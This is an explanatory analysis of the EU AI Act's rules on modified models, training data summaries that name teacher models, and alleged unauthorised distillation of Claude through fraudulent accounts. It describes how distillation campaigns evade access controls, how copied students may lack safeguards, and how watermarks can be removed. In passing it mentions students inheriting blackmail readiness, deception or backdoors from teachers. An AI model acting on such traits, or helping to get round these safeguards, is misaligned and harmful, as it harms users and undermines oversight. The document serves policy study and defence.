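In its General FAQ, the European Commission says the high threshold is meant to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. A low threshold would create many more providers. The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been. Each popular open model can have many fine-tuned versions, often made by individuals or small companies with no legal staff.

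The Commission made the threshold relative to treat large and small models alike. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute to train on the same amount of data. A fixed limit would therefore have allowed much less fine-tuning of large models than of small ones.

The European Commission also calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It accepts that few current modifications may meet the criterion, but expects more to meet it as developers use more compute to modify models. It may also change its approach. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls the threshold quite high.

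Hacker and Holweg give an economic argument for concentrating duties on original providers. One company at the source can usually prevent a problem more cheaply than a thousand companies that build on its model. This is convincing for faults already in Qwen's weights, but much less so for traits that come from R1's outputs, since Alibaba had no part in choosing those examples and DeepSeek knew where they came from.

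Protecting small developers is a good reason not to demand full documentation for every fine-tune, but a weaker reason to require nothing below the one-third compute threshold. A developer that trains a model on another model's answers normally knows which model it used and could name it in a sentence.

### Structuring development to avoid the duties

A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Hacker and Holweg expect firms to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers, and advise them to do so. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call such conduct "avoision", meaning that it complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves money. They cite estimates that compliance with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models, or raise development costs by up to 17%.

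Their paper appeared before the final Guidelines and does not discuss the one-third rule, but it identifies avoiding burdensome roles as one type of avoision. Because companies had only begun to adapt to the Act, its evidence comes mostly from other industries. Chrysler, for example, designed a 2001 car so that it would count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less strict for trucks.

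The modifier rule seems open to similar tactics. Three companies could modify a model one after another, each using 30% of the original's compute. Together they would add 90%, but none would exceed the one-third threshold, and section 3.2 has no rule for adding up successive modifications. If the companies were secretly working for the original provider, the Commission could treat their work as the provider's own. Independent companies that built on one another's releases would be harder to challenge.

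Under the consultation draft, according to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute, added to the original's, first took the total above 10^25 FLOP. They welcomed this as a way to stop companies from splitting up a systemic-risk model's development. The final section 3.2 omits this rule. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25. But the original provider stayed below the systemic-risk threshold, and the modifier used only 28% of the original's compute, so on the indicator alone, neither has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still try to designate the modified model as a systemic-risk model, but it would first have to decide who its provider is.

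DeepSeek cannot have designed its distilled models around the one-third rule, because it released them three months before the Commission opened its consultation on the draft. A company doing the same today would not need to design around the rule, because a data set like DeepSeek's is hundreds of times too small to reach the threshold. Doing so is useful mainly to developers that add trillions of tokens to an existing model.

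## The published training data summaries: what they reveal about teacher models

DeepSeek chose to name its teacher models, but a company that counts as the provider of a general-purpose model must use a template for its training data summary that has a field for them. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a tracker kept at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 published summaries in December 2026. One names more than 60 teacher models from other companies, while others name none.

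### What the summaries are for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives five reasons for publishing this information:

- Copyright holders can find out whether a provider may have used their work.
- People can exercise their data protection and consumer rights more easily.
- System providers can judge how diverse the training data are and take steps against discrimination or the neglect of some languages and cultures.
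- Researchers can study a model's limitations and the risks of its data.
- Markets become more transparent and competitive.

The notice discusses distillation under competition. The Commission expects that information about distillation will help users and companies understand how others have used their data and models, and avoid lock-in (dependence on one supplier). This mainly serves the owner of the teacher model. The notice does not mention that a student can take on its teacher's behaviour, and safety is not among the five purposes. The closest it comes to either is the point about discrimination and the reference to researchers studying risks and harms.

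The choice of purposes matters because the European Commission requires specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law. Someone who wants to know whether a model inherited a prejudice can appeal to the right to non-discrimination. It is harder to find a right that would justify asking for more detail because a teacher model tended to deceive.

### What providers must disclose

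Five fields of the template can reveal something about inheritance.

| Field | What the provider must publish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Model dependencies | The name of any general-purpose model it modified, if that model was already on the EU market | An unreleased base model |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the rest | Which model wrote a synthetic dataset |
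| 2.2.2 Private datasets from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Which model wrote a synthetic dataset |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawlers, dates, types of website and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) | Which pages a model wrote |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and information about any others | Amounts, and models that only cleaned or enriched data |

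Field 1.2 covers inheritance through weights and works well in simple cases. For example, NVIDIA wrote in its summary for a small vision model that it had developed the model from Nemotron Nano 12B v2, so a reader knows which other summary to look for.

The field is less useful when two models share an unreleased starting point, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably do. If their common checkpoint was never on the EU market, OpenAI would not have to mention it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior model, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) has the same wording. Depending on what OpenAI means by a "prior model", both statements can be true even if each model shares early weights with one of its teachers, which is when hidden inheritance is most likely.

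Field 2.5 covers synthetic data that the provider created or commissioned to train its model directly on another model's outputs. The European Commission mentions distillation and AI feedback, in which one model's judgements steer the training of another. If the teacher is a general-purpose model on the market, the provider must name it and link to its summary, if one exists. For any other teacher, including the provider's own unreleased models, it must provide "information about" the model, including a general description of the teacher's training data if the provider knows it and the description is needed to protect people's rights or prevent circumvention of the other fields. Without this requirement, a company could train a private teacher on copyrighted books, train its public model on the teacher's outputs, and leave the books out of its summary.

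### What three companies have published

NVIDIA gives the fullest account of its teacher models in its August 2026 summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. The outside teachers include more than 20 Qwen models from Alibaba, ten models from DeepSeek, and others from Google, Mistral, Microsoft and OpenAI. NVIDIA also names 11 of its own unreleased teachers, such as "Teacher-STEM", "Teacher-Chat" and "Teacher-Agentic-Safety", each trained for a particular kind of work. It says each was trained on a different selection from "the same broad, multidisciplinary data pool" as the released models.

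Even this summary leaves out information that matters for inheritance. It gives a single list of teachers for several models, released between December 2025 and August 2026, so a customer who uses only the smallest model can't tell which teachers contributed to it. The names of the 11 unreleased teachers all contain "Nemotron-3-Ultra", which suggests NVIDIA made them from the same base as its largest released model. If so, teacher and student had related weights, but the template has no question about this and NVIDIA does not address it.

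OpenAI names three teachers for GPT-6 Astra, writing that it generated synthetic data with its own general-purpose models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4". There may have been others, since the list starts with "including" and GPT-5.6 is a family of models. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" to produce examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety, but it names none of them. If any of the third-party models is a general-purpose model on the market, its name belongs in the summary.

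Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, does not name any of the models that generated its synthetic data. In the field for teacher models on the market, Anthropic wrote that the data came from "speech to text models, large language models (LLM), and vision-language models (VLM)". In the next field, it wrote that some came from "Anthropic models not available on the market". A speech-to-text model is normally not general-purpose, so its name may not be required. But large language models usually are general-purpose, and the first field's instruction is to specify the name, so on a plain reading Anthropic's answer does not meet the template's requirements.

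A company's old model can also act as a teacher when the company trains a new model on user conversations, because chat logs contain the old model's answers as well as the users' questions. OpenAI reports that it may use conversations from ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic reports that it may use chats from users who allow it and data from its employees' use of internal-only models. Both companies disclose this under user data (field 2.4), where the template requires them to describe the product but not to name the model that wrote the answers.

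### Synthetic data that other people made

If someone other than the provider has published a model-generated dataset for free download, it belongs in field 2.1 rather than field 2.5. The provider has to name it there only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images, that the provider used. The provider can describe smaller datasets in general terms, and the European Commission only suggests that the description could mention synthetic content.

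This threshold is far too high to cover the datasets that pass on traits. If a provider trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset must exceed 300 billion tokens to count as large. The examples that DeepSeek used to train its six distilled models came to about 4.3 billion tokens, so the provider would not have to name even a dataset 60 times that size. The rule works better for a company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model, because its summary covers only the data used for the modification. If that company used 50 billion tokens of public text, a dataset of 4.3 billion would make up almost 9%, and the company would have to name it and link to it.

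Readers can't always identify a teacher model from a named dataset either. NVIDIA lists LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, two collections of real conversations between people and chatbots, among its large public datasets. The answers in WildChat come from ChatGPT, but the only OpenAI models among NVIDIA's named teachers are the two open-weight gpt-oss models. NVIDIA may have used only the users' questions and had other models answer them, but its summary doesn't make clear whether it did.

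Teacher models are even harder to trace in private datasets. A provider that hires a company to generate synthetic data must report the data in field 2.5 and name the teacher. But if it buys a dataset that the seller had already generated for the general market, the data seem to belong in field 2.2.2, which does not require the teacher's name. The provider may not even know which model was the teacher. OpenAI describes its private datasets only as data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", and Anthropic uses similar words.

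A provider usually cannot know which scraped pages a model wrote, even if it notices some machine-written answers, as DeepSeek did. A list of domains would give an outsider a rough idea of how much machine-written text a model might have been trained on, but NVIDIA lists only github.com and youtube.com, while Anthropic mentions top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net".

### Cleaning, captions and rewriting

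Field 2.5 also leaves out the use of AI to clean or enrich data. One of the Commission's examples is a model that writes text descriptions of images. The student learns from those descriptions what the images show. If the captioning model calls every doctor "he" and every nurse "she", the student can pick up the same assumption, yet the captioning model need not appear in the summary. Meta says that adding labels to existing data is one of its purposes in generating synthetic data.

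The line between enriching data and generating it is unclear. Developers often have a model rephrase web pages to make them clearer or more varied, and NVIDIA states that a substantial proportion of its corpus is synthetically generated or rephrased. Rephrased text should count as the output of a teacher, even though rephrasing could be called a kind of cleaning because the facts come from the original page. The rephrasing model chose the words, and the owl experiments suggest that the choice of words or numbers can be enough to carry a trait. NVIDIA seems to have interpreted the field broadly, because its list includes models made for captioning and reading documents.

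### No amounts

No field in the summary shows how much a teacher model contributed. The European Commission requires only the total size of the training data for each type of content, given as one of three ranges. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary whether a teacher generated a few hundred test questions or half the corpus.

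*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, from the European think tank Open Future, criticises this choice. Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and argues that the AI Office weakened the proposal. Precise figures would help most with visible traits, because a student model is more likely to copy a habit that appears often in its training data. They would help less with hidden traits, which also depend on training settings that the template does not cover.

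The template also does not require providers to say whether the student learned from finished text or from the teacher's probabilities, though they could do so in one sentence. Probabilities carry traits between different models more consistently than text does.

### Following a chain of teachers

A provider has to name only the models that generated its training data, not those models' own teachers. To make the earlier teachers traceable, the Commission says each summary should link to the teacher's summary, which names that model's teachers, and so on. This system would be efficient, but some of the summaries don't exist.

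NVIDIA's list of teachers includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of DeepSeek's six distilled models. DeepSeek may never have to publish a summary for it, so readers may be unable to trace the teachers any further back. Alibaba may owe a summary for the Qwen2.5 base model, but it would not be due until August 2027 and would not cover the examples DeepSeek used to train the distilled model.

Summaries are missing for newer teachers too. NVIDIA names two gpt-oss models as teachers, and GPT-OSS is among 46 models that the AI Accountability Lab believes need a summary but could not find one for. The lab also lists the summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra as missing, while GPT-5.6 Luna has one. A reader trying to trace GPT-6 Astra's teacher "GPT-5.6" may therefore find a summary for only one of the GPT-5.6 models. The tracker lists no summaries from Alibaba, the company with the most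 models on NVIDIA's list.

Some gaps may remain even after the August 2027 deadline. According to the European Commission, a provider of an older model may leave out information that it cannot find despite its best efforts, or that would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if it states and justifies the omission. Records of which model generated which examples in 2023 are likely to be among the first that companies lost.

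### How good the summaries are

Large companies were slow to publish training data summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models after August 2025 with only brief descriptions of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that they were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not yet enforce the duty. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began, which fits this explanation.

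*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the most detailed assessment. The AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla conducted the study, and Mozilla funded it. The team divided the template into eight sections and wrote 242 questions, such as whether the provider's name is present. One evaluator answered each question with 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), and a second evaluator checked the answers. More important questions received more weight. The team then calculated a transparency score, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, for whether people can find and understand it.

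In January 2026 the team found only four summaries, all from smaller organisations. It also assessed a similar document that Microsoft had published for Phi-4.

| Model | Overall transparency | Overall usefulness | Transparency on synthetic and other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% | 100% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% | 100% |
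| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% | 60% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% | 9% |

In the last column, a provider that reports no synthetic data can get full marks with very little text, because the team counted only questions that applied. That is probably why Apertus and Bria have no usefulness score for this section. Hugging Face lost points because it left out the field for teacher models on the market and put the information in the field for unreleased ones.

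The scores measure how well a provider filled in the template, not whether the template covers what matters for inherited traits. A summary could score 100% even if the teacher model it lists has dangerous traits. Blankvoort and colleagues also chose the scoring weights using their own judgement, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested them with providers or with people who would use the summaries.

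Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement, but they were worse. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports typical grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab complained of vague language, including in the synthetic data fields. By December, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 summary had a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra's had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's section on synthetic and other data 51% for transparency and 41% for usefulness, and the lab noted that Anthropic had not listed the models that generated the data.

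The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the office is now investigating whether providers are publishing summaries as required. Missing teacher names should be among the easier faults to prove, because the office can compare the summary with the provider's confidential documentation.

### The confidential documentation

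That documentation is the technical file that Article 53 requires. Under Annex XI, it must cover the type and provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The Code of Practice's transparency chapter contains a standard version, the Model Documentation Form. Each item on the form is marked to show which of the AI Office, national authorities and system providers are entitled to it.

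The form covers synthetic data in two places. Under data provenance, the provider indicates which kinds of sources it used, with synthetic data as one option. Both system providers and the authorities receive this item. Under the methods for obtaining and selecting data, the provider must also describe the models and methods it used to generate synthetic data. Only the authorities can see this description, and only if the AI Office requests it. National authorities have to go through the AI Office.

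A system provider can sometimes learn less about teachers from the form than from the public summary. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may learn from the form that the training data were partly synthetic, but it has to look in the summary for the teacher's name. If the summary lists only types of models, as Anthropic's does, the company can ask the model's provider for more. Article 53 entitles the company to information that helps it understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but whether that includes the teacher's identity is debatable.

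The AI Office can learn much more by asking which models generated the data, how the provider selected the examples and how it looked for bias. The question about bias comes closest to covering inherited traits, but a provider that checked for prejudice may not have checked for deception. Companies that have not signed the transparency chapter, such as NVIDIA and xAI, must still keep this documentation but can choose their own format. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, so the public summary may be the only legally required record of those models' teachers.

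### The case for short summaries

Companies have good reasons to protect some of this information. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Competitors can buy the same chips and read the same research papers, so much of a company's advantage comes from how it chooses and combines data. A list of teacher models with the number of tokens from each would give competitors much of what they need to copy that work.

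Recital 107 of the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due account of trade secrets. The European Commission applied this by requiring more detail in some fields than in others. For synthetic data, it describes the required information as limited to the names of teacher models on the market and some information about other teacher models.

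This defence is convincing for amounts and methods, but not for names. The Commission weighed trade secrets when it wrote the template and still decided that providers should name teachers that are on the market. A provider that withholds those names is asking for trade secrets to be weighed again, this time in its favour. NVIDIA's list also suggests that disclosing names alone is not ruinous, though NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips and may have less to lose than a company that depends on its models for income. Some providers may also withhold names because naming a rival's model could show that they used it without permission.

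### Proposals for fuller records

Some improvements would require only changes to the form. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that providers state at the top of every summary whether the model is new or modified, and link to the base model's summary or explain why there is none. They also propose that the AI Office host all the summaries on a central website. The AI Accountability Lab says its researchers came across some of the summaries only by accident. These changes would take providers little effort and would make it much easier to follow a chain of teacher models.

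A record designed for inherited traits would have to go further and give the ancestry of the student's starting weights, including unreleased checkpoints, and the names of all models that wrote or rewrote training text. It would also need to include each teacher's approximate share of the data, the form in which the student received the outputs, and whether any teacher shared weights with the student.

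Some providers already have part of this information, because estimating their compute for the systemic-risk threshold requires knowing roughly how many tokens of non-public data each teacher produced. Reporting each teacher's share in broad bands, such as under 1%, 1% to 10% and over 10%, would add little work for them and reveal much less than exact figures.

Others would have more work to do. Recording the source of each batch when a model generates it takes little effort, but reconstructing the source years later may be impossible. NVIDIA would have to sort more than 70 teachers by the models they taught. A small company would have to keep records for every dataset it downloads, and those datasets often come with no records of their own.

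If a teacher is another company's closed model, only that company knows which models it shares a checkpoint with, and it may regard this as a secret. Providers could give this information to the AI Office in confidence. The AI Office could then tell a student's provider that its teacher and base model are related, without revealing how. This would require a new duty, because the current documentation describes one model at a time.

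### Would naming the teacher help?

A teacher's name is most useful when people already know something about the teacher, such as Qwen's political censorship, which Conmy's Llama student picked up. A company that wants to use Nemotron can see more than 20 Qwen models on NVIDIA's list, so it has an obvious reason to ask Nemotron about Tiananmen before offering it to customers. A summary that mentions only "large language models" would not give the company that reason.

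Naming teacher models would also help after someone discovers a fault in one. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular open model, the summaries could show which other models had learned from it. Food companies record their suppliers for a similar reason, so that they can recall products when an ingredient turns out to be contaminated. Long lists and missing amounts matter less for this purpose, but if a summary doesn't name a teacher, nobody would know to check the model that learned from it.

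Teachers' names are much less useful for finding unknown hidden traits. They don't show what the student learned, and if only a teacher's developer can access it, nobody else can test the student for that teacher's habits. With more than 70 teachers, testing for the known traits of each is a large job, and it would still miss a preference that nobody had noticed in any teacher. A list of names also doesn't show which teacher shared weights with the student, although that is the best available indicator of risk.

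The summary's timing also limits its benefit. A provider has to publish it when placing the model on the market, after training is over, so it can prompt tests but cannot prevent the student from inheriting traits. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, compares data disclosure to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Hardly any customer of an AI model can act on the name "Qwen3-235B-A22B" the way a shopper can act on a label that lists sugar, so the benefit depends on researchers and system providers who have the skill, the money and enough access to test the student.

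## Copying Claude without permission: when the teacher's provider did not agree

A company that trained its model on a rival's outputs without permission has a strong reason not to name the teacher model. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs in this way. The AI Act has no rule specifically about unauthorised distillation, so the duties of both models' providers come from its general rules on disclosure, information and security.

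### The accusation and the evidence

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts aimed at |
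|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek used Claude in two ways that matter for inherited traits. It had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the scores could guide another model's training. A student can learn a teacher's preferences this way without seeing any of the teacher's text. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A student trained on these examples would learn to avoid politics even if Claude itself does not, because the avoidance comes from DeepSeek's instructions.

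Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that saw the same activity. This is evidence of who sent the questions, but it does not prove that a particular released model was trained on the answers, and Anthropic published no tests of the suspected student models. The evidence against MiniMax comes closest to showing this. Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

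Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the episode to argue for American export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Still, the number of exchanges it reports would be enough to pass on visible traits. Conmy's Llama student model picked up political censorship from about 20,000 of Qwen's answers, and even DeepSeek's campaign was more than seven times that size.

### Replies and later accusations

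None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Fortune (2026) presented the dispute as partly about where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models, so its complaint is about permission and false accounts, not the technique.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators. It said Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers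 and tech giants caught using Claude* gives a later figure of 151 million queries.

Alibaba did not reply to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, before it published an article on the letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He says that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress. Distillation is common, as Anthropic concedes, but that does not rebut the allegation about fake accounts.

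American officials then made similar accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named Anthropic's original three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot as well on 30 September. These accusations may not be independent, since Anthropic shares its technical findings with other AI companies and the authorities.

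In November, the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next large model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which can delay a company only if it was relying on other companies' outputs. This is the nearest thing to confirmation from the Chinese side, but the source was anonymous and Z.AI did not immediately respond.

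### Do Claude's safeguards survive copying?

Anthropic warns that copies are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. It offers no test of this claim, which is more plausible for some safeguards than for others.

Some protections, such as conversation filters and account monitoring, are outside the model. A student model cannot learn these from a teacher's answers, so the student's provider has to build them separately. Other protections are tendencies in the model's weights, such as refusing dangerous requests. A student can learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but prompts about coding and tool use would produce few of them.

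A student model can also pick up habits from its teacher's ordinary answers, as happened with a readiness to blackmail in Conmy's experiments, and it might pick up caution the same way. Anthropic's warning is therefore sound for external filters, but only a reasonable guess about what the student itself learned.

### What the copier would have to disclose

If the student is a general-purpose model on the EU market, its training data summary must name any general-purpose teacher that is also on the market, even one the provider had no right to use. If Z.AI had trained GLM-5.4 (released on 23 November 2026) on Claude's outputs and offered it in the EU, its summary would have to name Claude.

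A provider that names Claude as its model's teacher could be admitting a breach of contract. Contract law is probably Anthropic's main legal recourse in Europe, because EU copyright protects the intellectual creations of human authors, and text written by a model will rarely qualify. The AI Office could fine a provider for failing to name the teacher but not for breaking Anthropic's terms, since Article 53 does not require Anthropic's consent to use Claude's outputs.

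A company might defend an incomplete summary by arguing that it should not have to incriminate itself. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove. The defence would still be weak, because the duty to publish applies to every provider, and breaking Anthropic's terms is a private dispute rather than an infringement that the Commission investigates.

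If a company that copied Claude without permission names Claude in its summary, Anthropic can use the admission in court. If the company omits Claude, it risks a fine, but only if the AI Office finds out, and many companies would accept that risk. They could also write that "large language models" generated the data, as Anthropic did in its own summary for Claude Opus 5.

Naming the teacher only in the confidential technical documentation would remove part of this conflict. But several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, and providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to produce that documentation.

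The compute used to generate the copied answers also counts towards the student's training compute, with or without permission, but it is unlikely to change the student's tier. Suppose Alibaba had collected 151 million answers of 5,000 tokens each from a teacher that uses a trillion parameters per token. Generating them would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the systemic-risk threshold.

### Does the teacher's provider owe the copier information?

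The wording of Article 53 seems to exclude a company that only trains on Claude's answers, because such a company does not integrate Claude into its product. This reading is supported by the Act's definition of a downstream provider, which covers companies that integrate either their own model or one that another company provides "based on contractual relations".

A developer with permission might have a better claim to the teacher's documentation. Suppose a French company has a licence to train on a teacher's outputs, and builds an internal tool that sends the teacher questions, checks the answers and stores the good ones. The tool, which includes the teacher as a component, is arguably an AI system that the company puts into service for its own use. The company would then be a system provider and could ask for the documentation.

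Even if the AI Office accepted this argument, the company might not learn what it needs. A teacher's tendency to flatter users is arguably a limitation that the documentation must cover, if the provider knows about it. But the provider could reasonably leave out how easily the tendency passes to a student, because that is a fact about training another model.

A copier that used false accounts has no realistic claim to information from Anthropic, since it would have to identify itself to ask. It can still read what Anthropic publishes. The gap most affects companies that build products on the student model. They did nothing wrong, but they have a right to information only from the student's provider, which may be hiding which model it copied. Anthropic has no duty to inform them, because it did not make the student.

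### Is copying a cybersecurity failure?

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Recital 115, this protection should take into account threats including leaks, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and "model theft". The recital suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, a list that does not include outputs.

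The duty arguably covers distillation anyway. Security researchers use "model stealing" to mean copying a model by querying it many times, as well as taking its weights. Using fraudulent accounts is also a form of unauthorised access, and the recital mentions access controls among the possible measures.

The argument works for access but is much weaker for outputs. If thousands of false accounts use a systemic-risk model, the AI Office could reasonably ask whether the provider's checks were adequate. But an honest customer who pays for answers and later trains a model on them has not broken into anything. The answers have left the provider's systems, and only the contract limits what the customer does with them. The Code of Practice's security measures also concentrate on protecting unreleased weights.

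Another part of Article 55, which may be more relevant, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the use of their model. If outsiders can use Claude's answers to build a model with similar hacking skills and no safeguards, that risk arguably stems from the use of Claude. Anthropic has described this danger publicly, so it would struggle to argue to the AI Office that the risk was unforeseeable. Anthropic would have to reduce the risk, for example by detecting distillation, but this duty would not make it responsible for every bias in a student model.

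### Finding an undisclosed teacher

The AI Office can ask a provider which models generated its data, but it needs a way to check the answer. Anthropic could voluntarily hand over its account records, while outsiders have to examine the student model itself.

One way to identify a student model's teacher is to look for statistical fingerprints, which are patterns of wording that the two share. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues compared students with a list of candidate teachers on tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Shared words and phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but sequences of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, worked better. The method can only choose among the listed candidates.

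A fingerprint also cannot show how the student came to resemble the teacher. A model trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek's may have been, could sound like ChatGPT even if its developer never collected answers directly from ChatGPT.

Watermarks can provide stronger evidence. In a common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a new division at each position that depends on the preceding words. The model chooses green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If half of the vocabulary is green at each position, ordinary text of T words should contain about T/2 green words, and the strength of the evidence is

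z = (green words − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

Without a watermark, a text of 10,000 words should contain about 5,000 green words. If it contains 5,250, the z-score is 5, and the probability of a count that high by chance is about one in 3.5 million. A watermark can therefore be detected even if it favors green words only very slightly, provided there is enough text and the test does not count repeated phrases more than once.

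A student trained on watermarked text can pick up the preference for green words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They had a version of Llama 2 write watermarked answers to instructions, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on a mixture of watermarked and ordinary text. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. A student that had never seen watermarked text would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of producing such a result.

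The test suits companies that publish their weights, as several of the accused do. But it works only if the teacher's provider watermarked its text before anyone copied it, and if that text makes up a large enough share of the training data. At 5,000 tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 65 billion tokens, less than 1% of a 10-trillion-token training set. They could make up much more than 5% of a later fine-tuning stage, but further training might then weaken the trace.

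A newer study by Pan, Liu and colleagues, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), is less encouraging. They tested three ways a copier might remove the watermark while keeping what the student had learned. Two removed it completely, and one of them did so with little loss of the teacher's skills. Watermarks can therefore expose a copier that is careless or does not know its data were marked, but a missing watermark does not prove that a company is innocent.

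### Marking AI output under Article 50(2)

The AI Act has a separate rule on marking AI output, but it may not supply these watermarks. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since August 2026, with a short transition period for systems already on the market. It does not cover standard editing help or systems that barely alter the user's input.

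The article helps only a little with finding teachers. A mark that shows a text is artificial doesn't have to identify the model that wrote it or survive in a student trained on the text. For example, a label stored alongside a text disappears when someone copies the words into a training set. The duty falls on providers of AI systems, such as chatbots. It less clearly covers direct access to a model through an API, which is how developers usually collect training data.

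The marks could be more useful to developers who want to avoid inheriting traits by accident. If the marks survived on web pages, a company that crawls the web could exclude machine-written pages or count how many it had used.

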